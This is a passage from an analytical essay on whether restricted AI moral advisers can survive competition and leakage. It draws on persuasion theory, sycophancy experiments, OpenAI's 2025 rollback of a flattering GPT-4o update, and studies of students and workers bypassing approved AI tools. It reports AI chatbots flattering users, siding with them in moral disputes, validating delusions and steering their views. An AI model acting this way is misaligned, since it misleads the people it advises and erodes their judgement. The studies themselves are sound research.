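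A group with trustworthy advisers could also attract people who are tired of being manipulated. In Barnes's optimistic scenario, independent bodies certify some AI systems as truthful, and most people prefer those systems and filter out everything else. But people would need to adopt the truthful systems before persuasive ones became widespread, because whoever controls the persuasive systems could then take over the certification too. As a commenter on the post points out, developers can easily measure whether a philosophical argument persuaded people but not whether it is correct, so certification may also be weakest on the questions that moral reflection is about.

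### Whether rival advisers keep each other honest

Barnes's isolated groups each hear only one side. If people hear several sides, competition between persuaders may protect them, and a body of economic theory examines when it does. The 2015 revision of the working paper *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) illustrates the idea with a criminal trial.

The judge initially believes there is a 30 percent chance that the defendant is guilty. She wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts if the evidence raises that chance to at least 50 percent. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He can choose any investigation, but the judge knows how it works and sees its true result.

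Out of 100 such defendants, 30 are guilty. The prosecutor's best investigation flags all 30 of them, along with 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A flagged defendant is then 50 percent likely to be guilty, and the judge convicts all 60. No investigation could win more convictions. A rational judge's estimates of the probability of guilt must average 30 percent across all the cases, and she convicts only when her estimate is at least 50 percent, so she can convict at most 0.3 / 0.5 = 60 percent of the time.

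| Who chooses the investigation | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people among them | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defence attorney alone | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The prosecutor alone | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Both, in competition | 30 | 0 | 100 |

A defence attorney working alone would investigate nothing, and the judge would acquit every defendant. She would be right in 70 cases out of 100, the same as when she hears only the prosecutor. The prosecutor's investigation gives her real information, and she responds to it rationally, but only he benefits.

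When both attorneys take part, the defence can add a test that proves one of the 60 flagged defendants guilty. Only 29 of the other 59 are guilty, just under half, so the judge acquits them all. The prosecutor could respond with a test that clears one innocent person, so that exactly half of the remaining 58 are guilty. Each side can keep upsetting the other's plan by revealing a little more, until everything is revealed. In the model, the two attorneys choose at the same time, and full disclosure is the only outcome that neither would want to change.

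This works because either attorney can give the judge more information, but neither can take any away. Let v(μ) be an attorney's payoff when the judge believes in guilt with probability μ, and V(μ) the best average payoff the attorney could get by revealing more. The judge can hold a belief in equilibrium only if v(μ) = V(μ) for both attorneys, so that neither gains by revealing more. The prosecutor has nothing to gain at 0 or at any belief of 0.5 or higher, and the defence has nothing to gain at 1 or at any belief below 0.5. The condition therefore holds for both only at 0 and 1, where the judge is certain.

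Gentzkow and Kamenica prove more generally that adding persuaders, or setting their interests further apart, never makes the set of possible outcomes less informative. Their companion paper, *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016), extends the analysis to persuaders who see their results privately and may withhold them but can't fake them.

Someone who consults only one adviser may be protected too. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), several persuaders commit to what they will reveal, and the listener then picks one. If the persuaders are even slightly unsure of each other's preferences, she gets the full benefit of the information in every equilibrium. The result is weaker in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), where rivals for a listener's custom reveal more as their number grows, but reveal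 everything only in the limit of infinitely many rivals. A laboratory study by Wu and Ye, *Competition in Persuasion* (2021), provides some experimental support, since two competing senders revealed more in total than a lone one.

If AI advisers behaved like these attorneys, the minister could ask two rival chatbots her question and let each expose what the other left out. The risk of steering in the break-even condition would then be close to zero, and there would be little reason to restrict either chatbot.

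### Where the protection fails

The result holds only if the listener reasons perfectly and can process any amount of information without effort. Gentzkow and Kamenica say that this rules out a persuader who drowns out an opponent with useless messages. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments found a link between the number of claims and persuasion, which suggests that real listeners are easier to overwhelm.

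Superhuman persuasion could push the conviction rate above the 60 percent ceiling. Suppose the prosecutor is so eloquent that the judge overestimates the odds of guilt by a constant factor, whatever the evidence. The true odds are 30 to 70, so a factor of 7/3, or about 2.3, makes them even, and the judge convicts all 100 defendants without any investigation. An equally eloquent defence attorney would cancel this out, but a less eloquent one would not, and an adviser that may give only short answers is less eloquent by design. The exception is conclusive proof. If the defence proves that a defendant is innocent, the odds of guilt are zero, and multiplying zero by any factor leaves it at zero. Only on questions that a proof can settle, therefore, could an adviser with checkable output compete with a much more persuasive rival.

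The attorneys in the trial can choose tests that reveal the disputed fact, but few moral questions can be settled that way. Rival advisers could help the minister by catching each other's mistakes about economic growth or climate damage, but they could not test whether a harm matters less because it is distant in time.

The persuaders must also be free to reveal whatever they choose. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in an article with the same title as the working paper, find that the effect of competition is ambiguous in general and depends on which signals each persuader has available. Roughly, each one must be able to add any further information to what the others have revealed. An adviser confined to a fixed list of answers may be unable to add what is missing, so restricting every adviser could weaken the protection that competition offers.

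Competition also fails to reveal information that none of the rivals wants known. In a variation on the trial, the defendant has confessed to terrorism, and the question is whether the CIA got the confession legally or by torture. The attorneys still disagree about the verdict, but both want to keep terrorist groups from learning the CIA's methods. If c is the weight they give to this shared aim, then for values of c from 4 to 25 the judge can end up with any belief that is at most ½ − 1/√c or at least ½ + 1/√c. At c = 16, she may be left 25 or 75 percent sure, whereas attorneys with no shared aim would have made her certain. At c = 25, the lower of the two limits is 30 percent, which is where she started, so the attorneys may tell her nothing.

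Companies selling rival moral advisers might attack each other's answers, but they would all gain if people believed that talking to an AI is a good way to settle moral questions.

A restricted adviser might be useful here even if it wins no users from its rivals, provided that people also consult it. In the trial, a single yes or no is enough to reveal guilt if the judge knows how the adviser arrived at it. But the minister would have to seek this second opinion after a long conversation that has already given her a recommendation and reasons to trust it.

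## What individual users choose when both kinds of adviser are on offer

Under the break-even condition, a user keeps a restricted adviser only while the steering she fears from an unrestricted one outweighs the extra help it would give her. Nobody seems to have tested this by letting people choose between the two on moral questions. But researchers have let people choose between chatbots that flatter them and chatbots that don't. In 2025, OpenAI also repeatedly changed how much ChatGPT flattered its users, and their reactions give some idea of what people will tolerate.

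### A choice between three unlabelled chatbots

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, came closest to testing which kind of adviser people choose. They asked 500 American adults to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on, then discuss it for three turns with each of three chatbots, labelled only as Models A, B and C. The sycophantic chatbot agreed with the participant's views, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking a side, and the challenging one made counterarguments. Participants then picked the one they would most want to keep talking to.

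Of the 500 participants, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked at random. The margin of error is about 4 points either way, so the low end of the range is only just above half. The test statistic in the paper implies that about 25 and 20 percent chose the other two chatbots, so at least a fifth of participants preferred the one that argued with them. Neither the topic nor the order of the conversations made a detectable difference.

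People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the rest to say that it understood them best. They also found it easier to talk to than people who chose the challenging one did. But they were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice, and people who preferred the challenging chatbot more often said it was objective. In terms of the break-even condition, agreement made the help seem more valuable without making the advice seem more useful.

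All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone and format and the same maximum reply length, so the experiment isolates agreement well. To make the neutral version, the researchers had to run each reply through the model a second time to strip out validating language, because models like this tend to flatter by default. A developer who does nothing about sycophancy will therefore probably sell the kind of adviser that most participants chose.

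People's stated preferences would have given a different impression. In another of the team's studies, 228 participants rated emotional support and validation as much more important from someone close to them than from an AI, while practical information mattered about equally from both. Yet when 391 other people talked to either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one scored higher on emotional support and validation and no differently on information. Surveys asking whether people want an impartial moral adviser may therefore overstate how many would keep using one.

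### Three weeks with the same chatbot

Users who choose an adviser after three turns are relying on a first impression. Ibrahim and colleagues tested the effects of longer use in a three-week study of 1,364 participants, whom they randomly assigned to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Participants with a chatbot had twelve conversations of 7 to 20 turns each, on subjects such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical agreement could do some harm.

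Feeling understood by the chatbot was the only rating given after each conversation that rose over the three weeks. It rose in both groups, but it started higher and rose faster with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one, even though neither kept any memory of earlier conversations. People with the sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a 7-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 points against 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people.

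These effects are small, and the study doesn't measure loyalty directly because participants could not switch chatbots. But it suggests that a sycophantic adviser's appeal grows with use, and that a choice made after three turns therefore understates it. Three weeks of agreement changed whom participants wanted to consult, but did not make them more certain of their own views than people in the neutral group.

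In a separate study of 592 people, those who had just talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had discussed their situation enough, and expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand it. If agreement leaves users feeling that the matter is settled, they have little reason to consult another adviser, and a restricted adviser is less likely to survive as a second opinion.

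### When the agreeable adviser is wrong

Personal advice often includes a moral question, such as who should apologise after a quarrel. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how flattery affects people's answers to such questions in two experiments with 1,604 participants. The journal version, published in *Science* in 2026, added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

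In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had ruled against the poster in each case. Participants read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions either as justified and morally acceptable or as unjustified and unacceptable. The table gives the average ratings from participants with the sycophantic AI, which sided with them, relative to the ratings from the other participants.

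| What participants rated | Imagined conflict | Their own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the AI's responses | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in the AI's competence | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Trust in the AI's integrity | 6% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

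A sycophantic adviser increases the risk of a wrong conclusion and makes the user trust it more. Participants called the AI objective, fair or unbiased about as often when it flattered them as when it didn't. In the break-even condition, p rises and d falls. Some of the harm is also done to the other party to the quarrel, who isn't there to object, so a is below 1.

The added experiment, with 801 people, tested whether a warning label would help. Some participants thought a person had written the reply, and others knew an AI had. Those who knew trusted the reply less and rated it lower, but it changed their judgement of the conflict just as much.

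The weak point of these experiments is that they compared the sycophantic AI with one that disapproved of the user, so part of the preference may be a dislike of being told off. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because participants often read neutral replies as approval. Each person also used only one AI, and "likelihood of using it again" measures only what people intend to do. Ibrahim and colleagues addressed the first two problems by including a neutral chatbot and letting the same people try all three, and participants still preferred the one that agreed with them.

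Cheng and colleagues also measured how often existing models side with the user. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from the same forum, in all of which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and let each model answer only guilty or not guilty. On average, the models cleared the poster 51 percent of the time. The forum's verdicts are not moral truth, and the team ran its tests between March and August 2025, so newer models may do better. But the answers were sycophantic even though they were about as narrow as an oracle's. Limiting an adviser to one bit stops it from arguing a user into a view, but it can still tell her that the view she already has is right.

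A company that was losing users to fuller advice might compete by training its yes-or-no adviser to say "yes, you were right" more often. The adviser would still be restricted, but the restriction would do little for anyone's moral reflection.

### Acting on advice

People's liking for an adviser matters more if they follow its advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, reports a trial with 2,302 British residents. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, as did 59.5 percent of the control group, which had received suggestions about hobbies.

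The advice brought no lasting gain in well-being. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, and by the follow-up the groups did not differ. When asked how much better the advice had made them feel, people who followed it answered about a point higher on a 5-point scale than those who didn't, but the difference was just as large for advice about hobbies. This is roughly what one would expect of a credence good, since users can be satisfied with advice on a serious problem even if it helped them no more than a pleasant chat.

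Participants were also no more careful when more was at stake. More than 60 percent followed advice that the researchers' software rated as high-stakes, and 62 percent followed advice on problems they considered very severe. The break-even condition implies that users should be warier of being steered when the possible harm h is greater, but participants showed little sign of this. Following the advice may still have been sensible, because only 0.09 percent of the AI's messages contained anything potentially harmful, and the researchers' filter caught those.

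Two of the trial's weaker findings are relevant to restriction. The AI's messages were about the same length on average for people who followed its advice and people who didn't, which hints that short replies need not reduce an adviser's influence. The trial also found no link between sycophancy overall and following advice, although a later breakdown of the data did find one for flattery. Both findings are correlations, and participants reported their own behaviour. Each participant had only one adviser, so the trial measured how much people rely on an unrestricted AI but not whether they would have preferred another kind.

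### The update that won its tests

Companies see users' choices on a much larger scale. The best account of what OpenAI saw is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The internal details that follow come from that investigation.

By April 2025, OpenAI treated the share of users who returned to ChatGPT each day or week as an important measure of success. Engineers preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model, built many candidates and put the best few through A/B tests, which compare how different groups of users behave when given different versions. Users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt wrong because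 it went too far in validating users and keeping them talking, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and released it on 25 April.

The most vocal users hated the update and complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One who jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal was told the idea had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that another user, who pretended to have an eating disorder, received affirmations celebrating hunger. Within two days OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update, and its post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) dates the start of the rollback to 28 April. In the post, OpenAI acknowledged that the model had not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI traced the fault to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users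 had liked.

The same update may have won the tests and then failed in public because each tester saw only the praise addressed to them, which may have seemed deserved. After the release, people could see what ChatGPT said about other people's worst ideas. The people who complained were also self-selected, and the average user may have gone on liking HH. Either way, public ridicule would probably expose flattery on moral questions less often, because it is much easier to see that a soggy cereal café is a bad idea than that a discount rate is too high.

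The withdrawal was also less complete than it looked. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which it kept because it was better at mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had in effect called that version too sycophantic as well when he complained about "the last couple of" updates. A moderately flattering ChatGPT therefore remained the default through the spring and early summer.

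### What happened when ChatGPT became less agreeable

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Outside experts told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was safer. Some users complained that it was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be 1.2 million of its roughly 800 million weekly users. A very large number of such complaints could therefore still come from a tiny minority.

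In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four employees, he wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. One goal in a memo linked in the message was to raise daily users by 5 percent by year's end. By the middle of that month, Sam Altman had announced that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could give users more of what they missed.

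OpenAI mostly left the choice to users, who could now pick a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that spring, the company had promised to give users more control over the chatbot's behaviour and to put more weight on long-term satisfaction in training. It also added reminders to take breaks, and said it would check users' ages and give teenagers a more restrictive model. It has since begun to retire GPT-4o, the old favourite. Outside developers would lose access to a version of it in February 2026, according to a report listed by Ground News' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

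Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment could choose freely between styles, and most chose the sycophantic one. This is a reason to doubt that personality options will reduce flattery much, and Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that developers will have to change the models themselves. But OpenAI came under pressure after it had made such a change. About two months after releasing a less agreeable default, it announced that ChatGPT could be friendlier again.

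The episode suggests that a company loses users when it makes its adviser less pleasing, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people used ChatGPT less because of GPT-5's manner. The new model also differed in many other ways, and rivals such as Google were improving their own products at the same time. Nor was GPT-5 a restricted adviser. It answered as freely as its predecessor, and users objected because it was less warm.

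### Users who notice

Some people notice flattery and act on it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum between July and December 2025. Users described detecting the flattery by proposing business ideas they knew to be bad, pretending to be somebody else, or asking the same question with the opposite slant. Others compared the chatbot's answers with those from Claude or Gemini.

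Some users learned to skip the compliments, while others moved to a rival chatbot or stopped discussing personal matters with AI altogether. About 8 percent of the discussion concerned custom instructions for making ChatGPT more critical. One user went further and built a kind of restricted adviser for their own use, a mode in which the chatbot just answers the question, so asking for the sum of one and one produces only "2". The same user kept another mode in which the chatbot takes the initiative, and could switch between the two with a word.

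Some people want less from a chatbot, which favours restricted advisers. Users usually lose something by choosing a restricted adviser, but someone tired of padding and praise could lose almost nothing, at least on simple questions. They may lose more on hard ones. Some users who had tried custom instructions felt they made ChatGPT less intelligent.

Some users also defend flattery. Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 9.5 percent of the discussion was negative about sycophancy and about 10 percent was positive. People who had been through trauma or were isolated said that a validating chatbot had helped them, and a few credited it with saving their lives. The percentages are rough because the researchers counted words from prepared lists, and a forum for enthusiasts doesn't represent the public. More importantly, people who never notice that a chatbot is flattering them won't post about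 it.

A California woman's account in OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) shows how a user can stop noticing false claims. When ChatGPT told her that she was 42,000 years old, she thought it was crazy. The chatbot insisted, and after a while, she says, "it gets to feel real". She already believed in past lives and her case is extreme, but it resembles the slow fall in d that the break-even condition allows for.

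### From flattery to breadth

The neutral chatbot that lost to the sycophantic one could still converse freely. An adviser limited to a number or a yes would probably appeal even less to people who chose a chatbot because it understood them. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study enjoyed talking to an AI less when its replies were short and slow, which is consistent with this. If this is right, more than the 54.6 percent who preferred the sycophantic chatbot would leave a restricted adviser.

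People may want sympathy about a quarrel with a sister but a short, dry answer about how much to give to charity. Flattery appeals to people's wish to be right about themselves, which matters less when a finance minister is choosing a discount rate, though it can still play a part. The 45.4 percent who turned down the sycophantic chatbot had only a few minutes of conversation to judge by, with no warning about its effects and no label telling them which chatbot was which. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may shift once people can see the sycophancy, but nobody has yet tested this with all the options labelled.

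A large minority of willing users would be enough to keep a restricted adviser in business. It would give less assurance that a society's moral reflection is protected, particularly if the people who leave are those who most want an adviser to tell them they are right.

### A direct test

To find out what people would give up for a restricted adviser, researchers would have to vary the breadth of advice and the amount of flattery separately, using four advisers built on the same model.

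| | Inclined to agree with the user | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Discusses the question freely and supports her view | Discusses the question freely without taking her side |
| Restricted | Answers yes or no, and leans towards the answer she wants | Answers yes or no on its best estimate |

Ibrahim and colleagues compared the two open-ended advisers. Comparing the two neutral ones would measure how much the restriction itself reduces an adviser's appeal, without flattery affecting the result. Another version could give long answers made up only of steps the user can check, since people may mind losing conversation much more than losing unverifiable claims.

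Participants would bring a moral question they actually had to decide, such as whether to move a parent into a care home or how much of an inheritance to give away. They would spend a week with each adviser and then choose freely between them. The free-choice period would last several months because people's feeling that a chatbot understands them was still growing after three weeks. The researchers would count conversations instead of asking participants about their intentions. They would also need permission to record participants' use of outside chatbots, which students already turn to when a school's own AI holds back answers.

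The researchers could use payments to measure the restriction cost. Each week, they would offer participants a random sum to use only the restricted adviser. The smallest sum a person accepts would show roughly how much she values what she gives up. If the typical participant would give up flattery for £2 a week but wanted £10 to give up explanations, breadth would be the bigger obstacle, and the existing studies of sycophancy would have missed most of the problem.

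The test could also check whether unrestricted advisers make users less cautious. In a side task with a small real donation, the researchers could secretly make the open-ended adviser favour one of two equally good charities, and tell participants afterwards, as Cheng and colleagues did with their manipulation. Before and after the task, participants would estimate how likely each adviser was to mislead them. If the steered participants came to see the open-ended adviser as safer and stayed with it longer, then d does fall in the way that makes a restricted adviser hard to return to. Giving half the participants accurate figures on steering would show whether information is enough to keep them with the restricted adviser.

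Even this design could not show which adviser led people to better moral conclusions. The researchers would have no correct answers to check against, and a participant whose adviser had successfully steered her would probably still endorse her decision a year later.

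## What members do when their institution supplies a restricted assistant

A finance ministry worried about AI advisers steering its officials can install a restricted assistant on every official's computer and block the alternatives, but some officials will still consult an unrestricted adviser on their phones. An official can get a yes or no from the ministry's assistant at her desk and ask ChatGPT for the reasons on the train home, so the ministry will still see high usage of its own assistant.

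Unlike a private user's conscience, an institution can penalize members for switching to an unrestricted assistant. In the break-even condition, the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught is added to the harm a member expects from switching. In the earlier illustration, an official who bears a fifth of the harm expects to lose 6 points by switching and gain 15, so the expected penalty must be 9 points for her to break even. If the ministry catches one leak in ten, the penalty itself must be equivalent to 90 points for her, six times the value of the extra help.

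Nobody appears to have measured how often people given a restricted moral adviser turn to an unrestricted one. The best measurements of such switching come from universities, where many students now have AI tutors that withhold full solutions, while general chatbots provide them.

### Tutors that withhold the solution

*Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (Eastwood, Denny and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 132 students in an introductory Python course at a large American university. The students had a week to write one short program and fix two faulty ones with help from an AI tutor. None of the tutor's four versions would give a complete solution. Two gave brief, direct explanations, and two were Socratic, replying only with guiding questions. One version of each kind had access to the problem and the student's code ("full context"), while the other had access only to the conversation.

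Afterwards, 20 students (15 percent) reported that they had also used another chatbot. The rate was 23 percent (7 of 30) among students with the full-context Socratic tutor and 9 to 15 percent in the other three groups, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.48). At the other groups' average rate, about three fewer of those 30 students would have reported this. With so few students, the true rate for such a tutor could plausibly be from about 12 to 41 percent.

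Most of those who went elsewhere complained of inadequate guidance, and one called the tutor "super rigid". Students with the full-context Socratic tutor also rated it significantly lower for helping them finish, with an average of 3.5 out of 5 compared with at least 4.1 in the other groups. They did not appear to learn more from it. When later asked to explain one of the bugs, 48 percent did so fully, compared with 67 percent of those whose tutor had the same information but explained things directly, though this difference was not significant.

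The trial probably understates leakage, because students reported it themselves and the analysis excluded anyone who never used the supplied tutor, which would include students who went straight to ChatGPT. Some students may open a second chatbot out of habit rather than because the supplied tutor is restricted. Eastwood and colleagues had no group with an unrestricted tutor, so their trial can't show how much of the leakage the restrictions caused.

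### Getting around the tutor

Members can also keep using a restricted assistant while trying to get around its restrictions. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500 conversations between students and AI systems in university science and computing courses. Of these, 400 were with tutors designed to guide students with hints and questions, and 100 were with an unrestricted assistant.

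The team reports that 49.0 percent ignored the guidance, 20.8 percent reworded their question to avoid it, and 18.3 percent asked outright for the answer. These figures appear to be shares of the replies that resisted guidance, not of all students or replies. The team scored each reply 1 if it rejected the guidance and 0.5 if it bypassed it, so the average for the restricted tutors would have been much higher than the reported 0.227 if nearly nine in ten replies had been evasive.

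The unrestricted assistant also offered some guidance, and students resisted it about as much as the restricted one (0.223). Greater strictness may still increase resistance. In a biochemistry course, students first used a tutor that gave answers when pressed, and later in the semester used one that withheld them longer. They resisted the stricter tutor about twice as much (0.326 against 0.156), though they were also closer to their final exams by then. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) reports similar reluctance at another university, where students typically ignored the assistant's follow-up questions.

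An institution could reduce resistance by letting its assistant relax the restriction when members push back, but the restriction would then protect people less. If an adviser can only answer yes or no, a member who wants more has to go elsewhere. Kobler and colleagues could not have observed this, because the tutor's records of a student stop when the student gives up on it and opens ChatGPT.

### When students preferred a document to a chatbot

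People don't always choose the more flexible tool. In *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics*, Hahn, Falkenberg and colleagues (2026) gave 86 students at the University of Göttingen one of three aids for a problem in electromagnetism. One group had a chatbot that presented a worked solution and took questions, another had the same solution as a fixed document, and the third had only the lecture script. Students found the chatbot significantly easier to use than the script.

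For a later homework problem, 46 of these students could choose between a chatbot and a document. In each of the original groups, 62 to 71 percent used only the document, and at most 8 percent used only the chatbot. None of the 16 students who had worked with the chatbot the first time used only the chatbot.

This result is encouraging for advisers whose output can be checked. The document could not converse, flatter or adapt to its reader, and it showed every step. But it also contained the complete solution, while the chatbot kept pausing to ask questions. Hahn and colleagues suggest that students with homework to finish may have wanted the solution with as little interaction as possible, though they did not test this. They also asked only about the two aids they supplied. Between 15 and 31 percent of each group used neither, and some of those students may have used an outside chatbot.

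If effort explains which assistant members choose, how often they switch to unrestricted ones depends on what the restriction withholds. A tutor helps with the reasoning but withholds the answer, while a student who has to finish by midnight might be satisfied with just a number. An adviser limited to yes or no withholds the reasoning. An official who has to defend a discount rate to colleagues needs arguments, so she would have a stronger motive to switch from that adviser than from one that gave her a derivation she could check.

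### What people say they want

Students often say they want the kind of help a restricted tutor gives. In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 330 students at three Chinese secondary schools about AI tutors in mathematics. When stuck, 65.6 percent wanted hints so they could keep thinking, and only 3.0 percent wanted the correct answer. Asked in an open question what a tutor should never do, 54.9 percent wrote that it should never give the answer directly.

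Teachers had passed on the invitations, which may have encouraged respectable replies. Students may also describe an ideal tutor they would not use themselves, or mean what they say but act differently under pressure, for example by wanting the answer instead of hints the night before an exam. In the biochemistry course that Kobler and colleagues studied, nearly 60 percent of the semester's use of the stricter tutor fell in a single exam week. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys of American science and engineering students in which reported use was more evenly divided. About 54 percent used AI to support their own reasoning and 46 percent used it as a shortcut to answers.

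Chen, Molnar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes*, asked 41 university instructors to discuss a teaching problem with two chatbots for ten minutes each. A Socratic version asked short, reflective questions, and a "narrative" version offered long lists of suggestions. The Socratic version wrote a median of 431 words per conversation, and the narrative version wrote 1,765.

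Twenty-one instructors preferred the narrative version and 13 the Socratic, but 18 credited the Socratic version with what they had learned and 13 credited the narrative. Instructors credited the version they preferred in only 39 percent of cases. "I just want it to give me the solution," one said. The two versions ran on different models, so the preference may partly reflect the quality of the advice, and the researchers relied on the instructors' own judgement of what they had learned. Even so, some people seem to prefer fuller advice while believing that narrower advice taught them more. Persuading members that a restriction is good for them may therefore not stop them from switching to an unrestricted assistant.

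Experiencing the consequences might work better. In a course described in *Characterizing Students' LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning* (2026), only 23 of 68 students used AI on their assignments, mostly before the first midterm exam. The exams had the same kinds of tasks as the assignments, so students who had let AI do the work soon saw the consequences. Students who had not used AI did considerably better on the first midterm, although weaker students may have been more likely to use it. In terms of the break-even condition, the students bore the harm themselves and the exam made it visible, whereas a minister has no comparable test to show that her discount rate was wrong.

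### Unapproved AI at work

Many employees use unapproved AI even though they can lose their jobs for breaking the rules. *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (Melbourne Business School, 2025) describes the largest academic survey, which the school's researchers conducted with the consulting firm KPMG between November 2024 and January 2025. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including over 32,000 workers. According to the school's *Media and Events* page, 58 percent of employees intentionally used AI at work, and almost half admitted to using it inappropriately.

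*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a technical paper on finding unapproved AI tools on company computers, quotes more detailed results from the same survey. About 70 percent used free public tools and 42 percent used tools from their employer. If both figures describe the same group, at least 12 percent used both, so an approved tool does not necessarily replace a public one. The paper also reports that 44 percent admitted breaking their employer's AI policies and that 61 percent had avoided revealing when they used AI.

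In a report for Germany's federal institute for occupational safety and health, Lehmer, Matthes and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of employees used AI at work. Most of them used it informally, meaning that their employer had not introduced the tool, though it had not necessarily forbidden it. In *Employees Use AI*, ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, describes the underlying 2024 survey of about 9,800 employees as representative.

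Companies report much less private AI use than employees do. Euro Security's *Shadow AI increasingly popular among employees* (2025) describes a trade association's survey of 604 German firms, in which 8 percent said private AI use was widespread, up from 4 percent a year earlier, and 17 percent knew of isolated cases. The questions put to companies and employees differ too much for a direct comparison, but if employees conceal their use, companies would probably report less of it. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) also concludes that unapproved use is widespread and persistent, though it draws largely on industry surveys, which deserve less weight.

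The surveys show that rules alone don't stop a lot of prohibited AI use, and that much of it is hidden. But they don't measure how often people who have a restricted adviser switch to an unrestricted one, because an employee can also break a policy by pasting confidential data into an approved chatbot, and many people use public tools because their employer offers nothing.

In interviews for *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), three blind or low-vision software professionals whose employers banned generative AI said they used it anyway on personal laptops. One described a choice between using it secretly and being slower than colleagues. Another, who sometimes supervised others, had "turned a blind eye" to such use when the work seemed better for it. AI makes up for some of the barriers these professionals face, so a ban is harder on them than on their colleagues.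 A restriction that is only a modest burden on the average member may still give a few members strong reasons to use outside tools. Those reasons will be weaker where the approved tool is good enough, and some professional tools do keep their users.

### A deliberating body of twelve

Suppose a ministry asks a panel of 12 to recommend a discount rate and gives them a restricted adviser. If each member leaks independently with probability q, the chance that at least one does is

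P = 1 − (1 − q)^12.

The table uses the rates that Eastwood and colleagues found among students. These rates are convenient for illustration but are not forecasts for a panel of experts.

| Chance that each member leaks | Expected number of leakers | Chance of at least one | Chance of a majority (7 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.1 | 68% | 0.003% |
| 15% | 1.8 | 86% | 0.07% |
| 23% | 2.8 | 96% | 0.9% |

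At all three rates, the panel is likely to have at least one leaker but very unlikely to have a majority. For a 90 percent chance of no leaks, the ministry would need to bring each member's rate below about 0.9 percent, a tenth of the lowest rate in the trial. Over ten questions, even the 9 percent rate would make at least one leak almost certain if every member decided independently each time.

But members probably don't decide independently. They face the same deadline and the same unhelpful answer, and one member may tell the others how useful an outside chatbot was. Suppose half the questions are easy and nobody leaks, while on the hard half each member leaks with a probability of 30 percent. The average rate is still 15 percent, but the chance of at least one leak on a given question falls from 86 to 49 percent, while the chance that a majority leaks rises from 0.07 to 1.9 percent. Shared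 pressures therefore leave more questions free of leaks but concentrate the leaks on hard questions, where the panel probably most needs protection.

### When one leak matters

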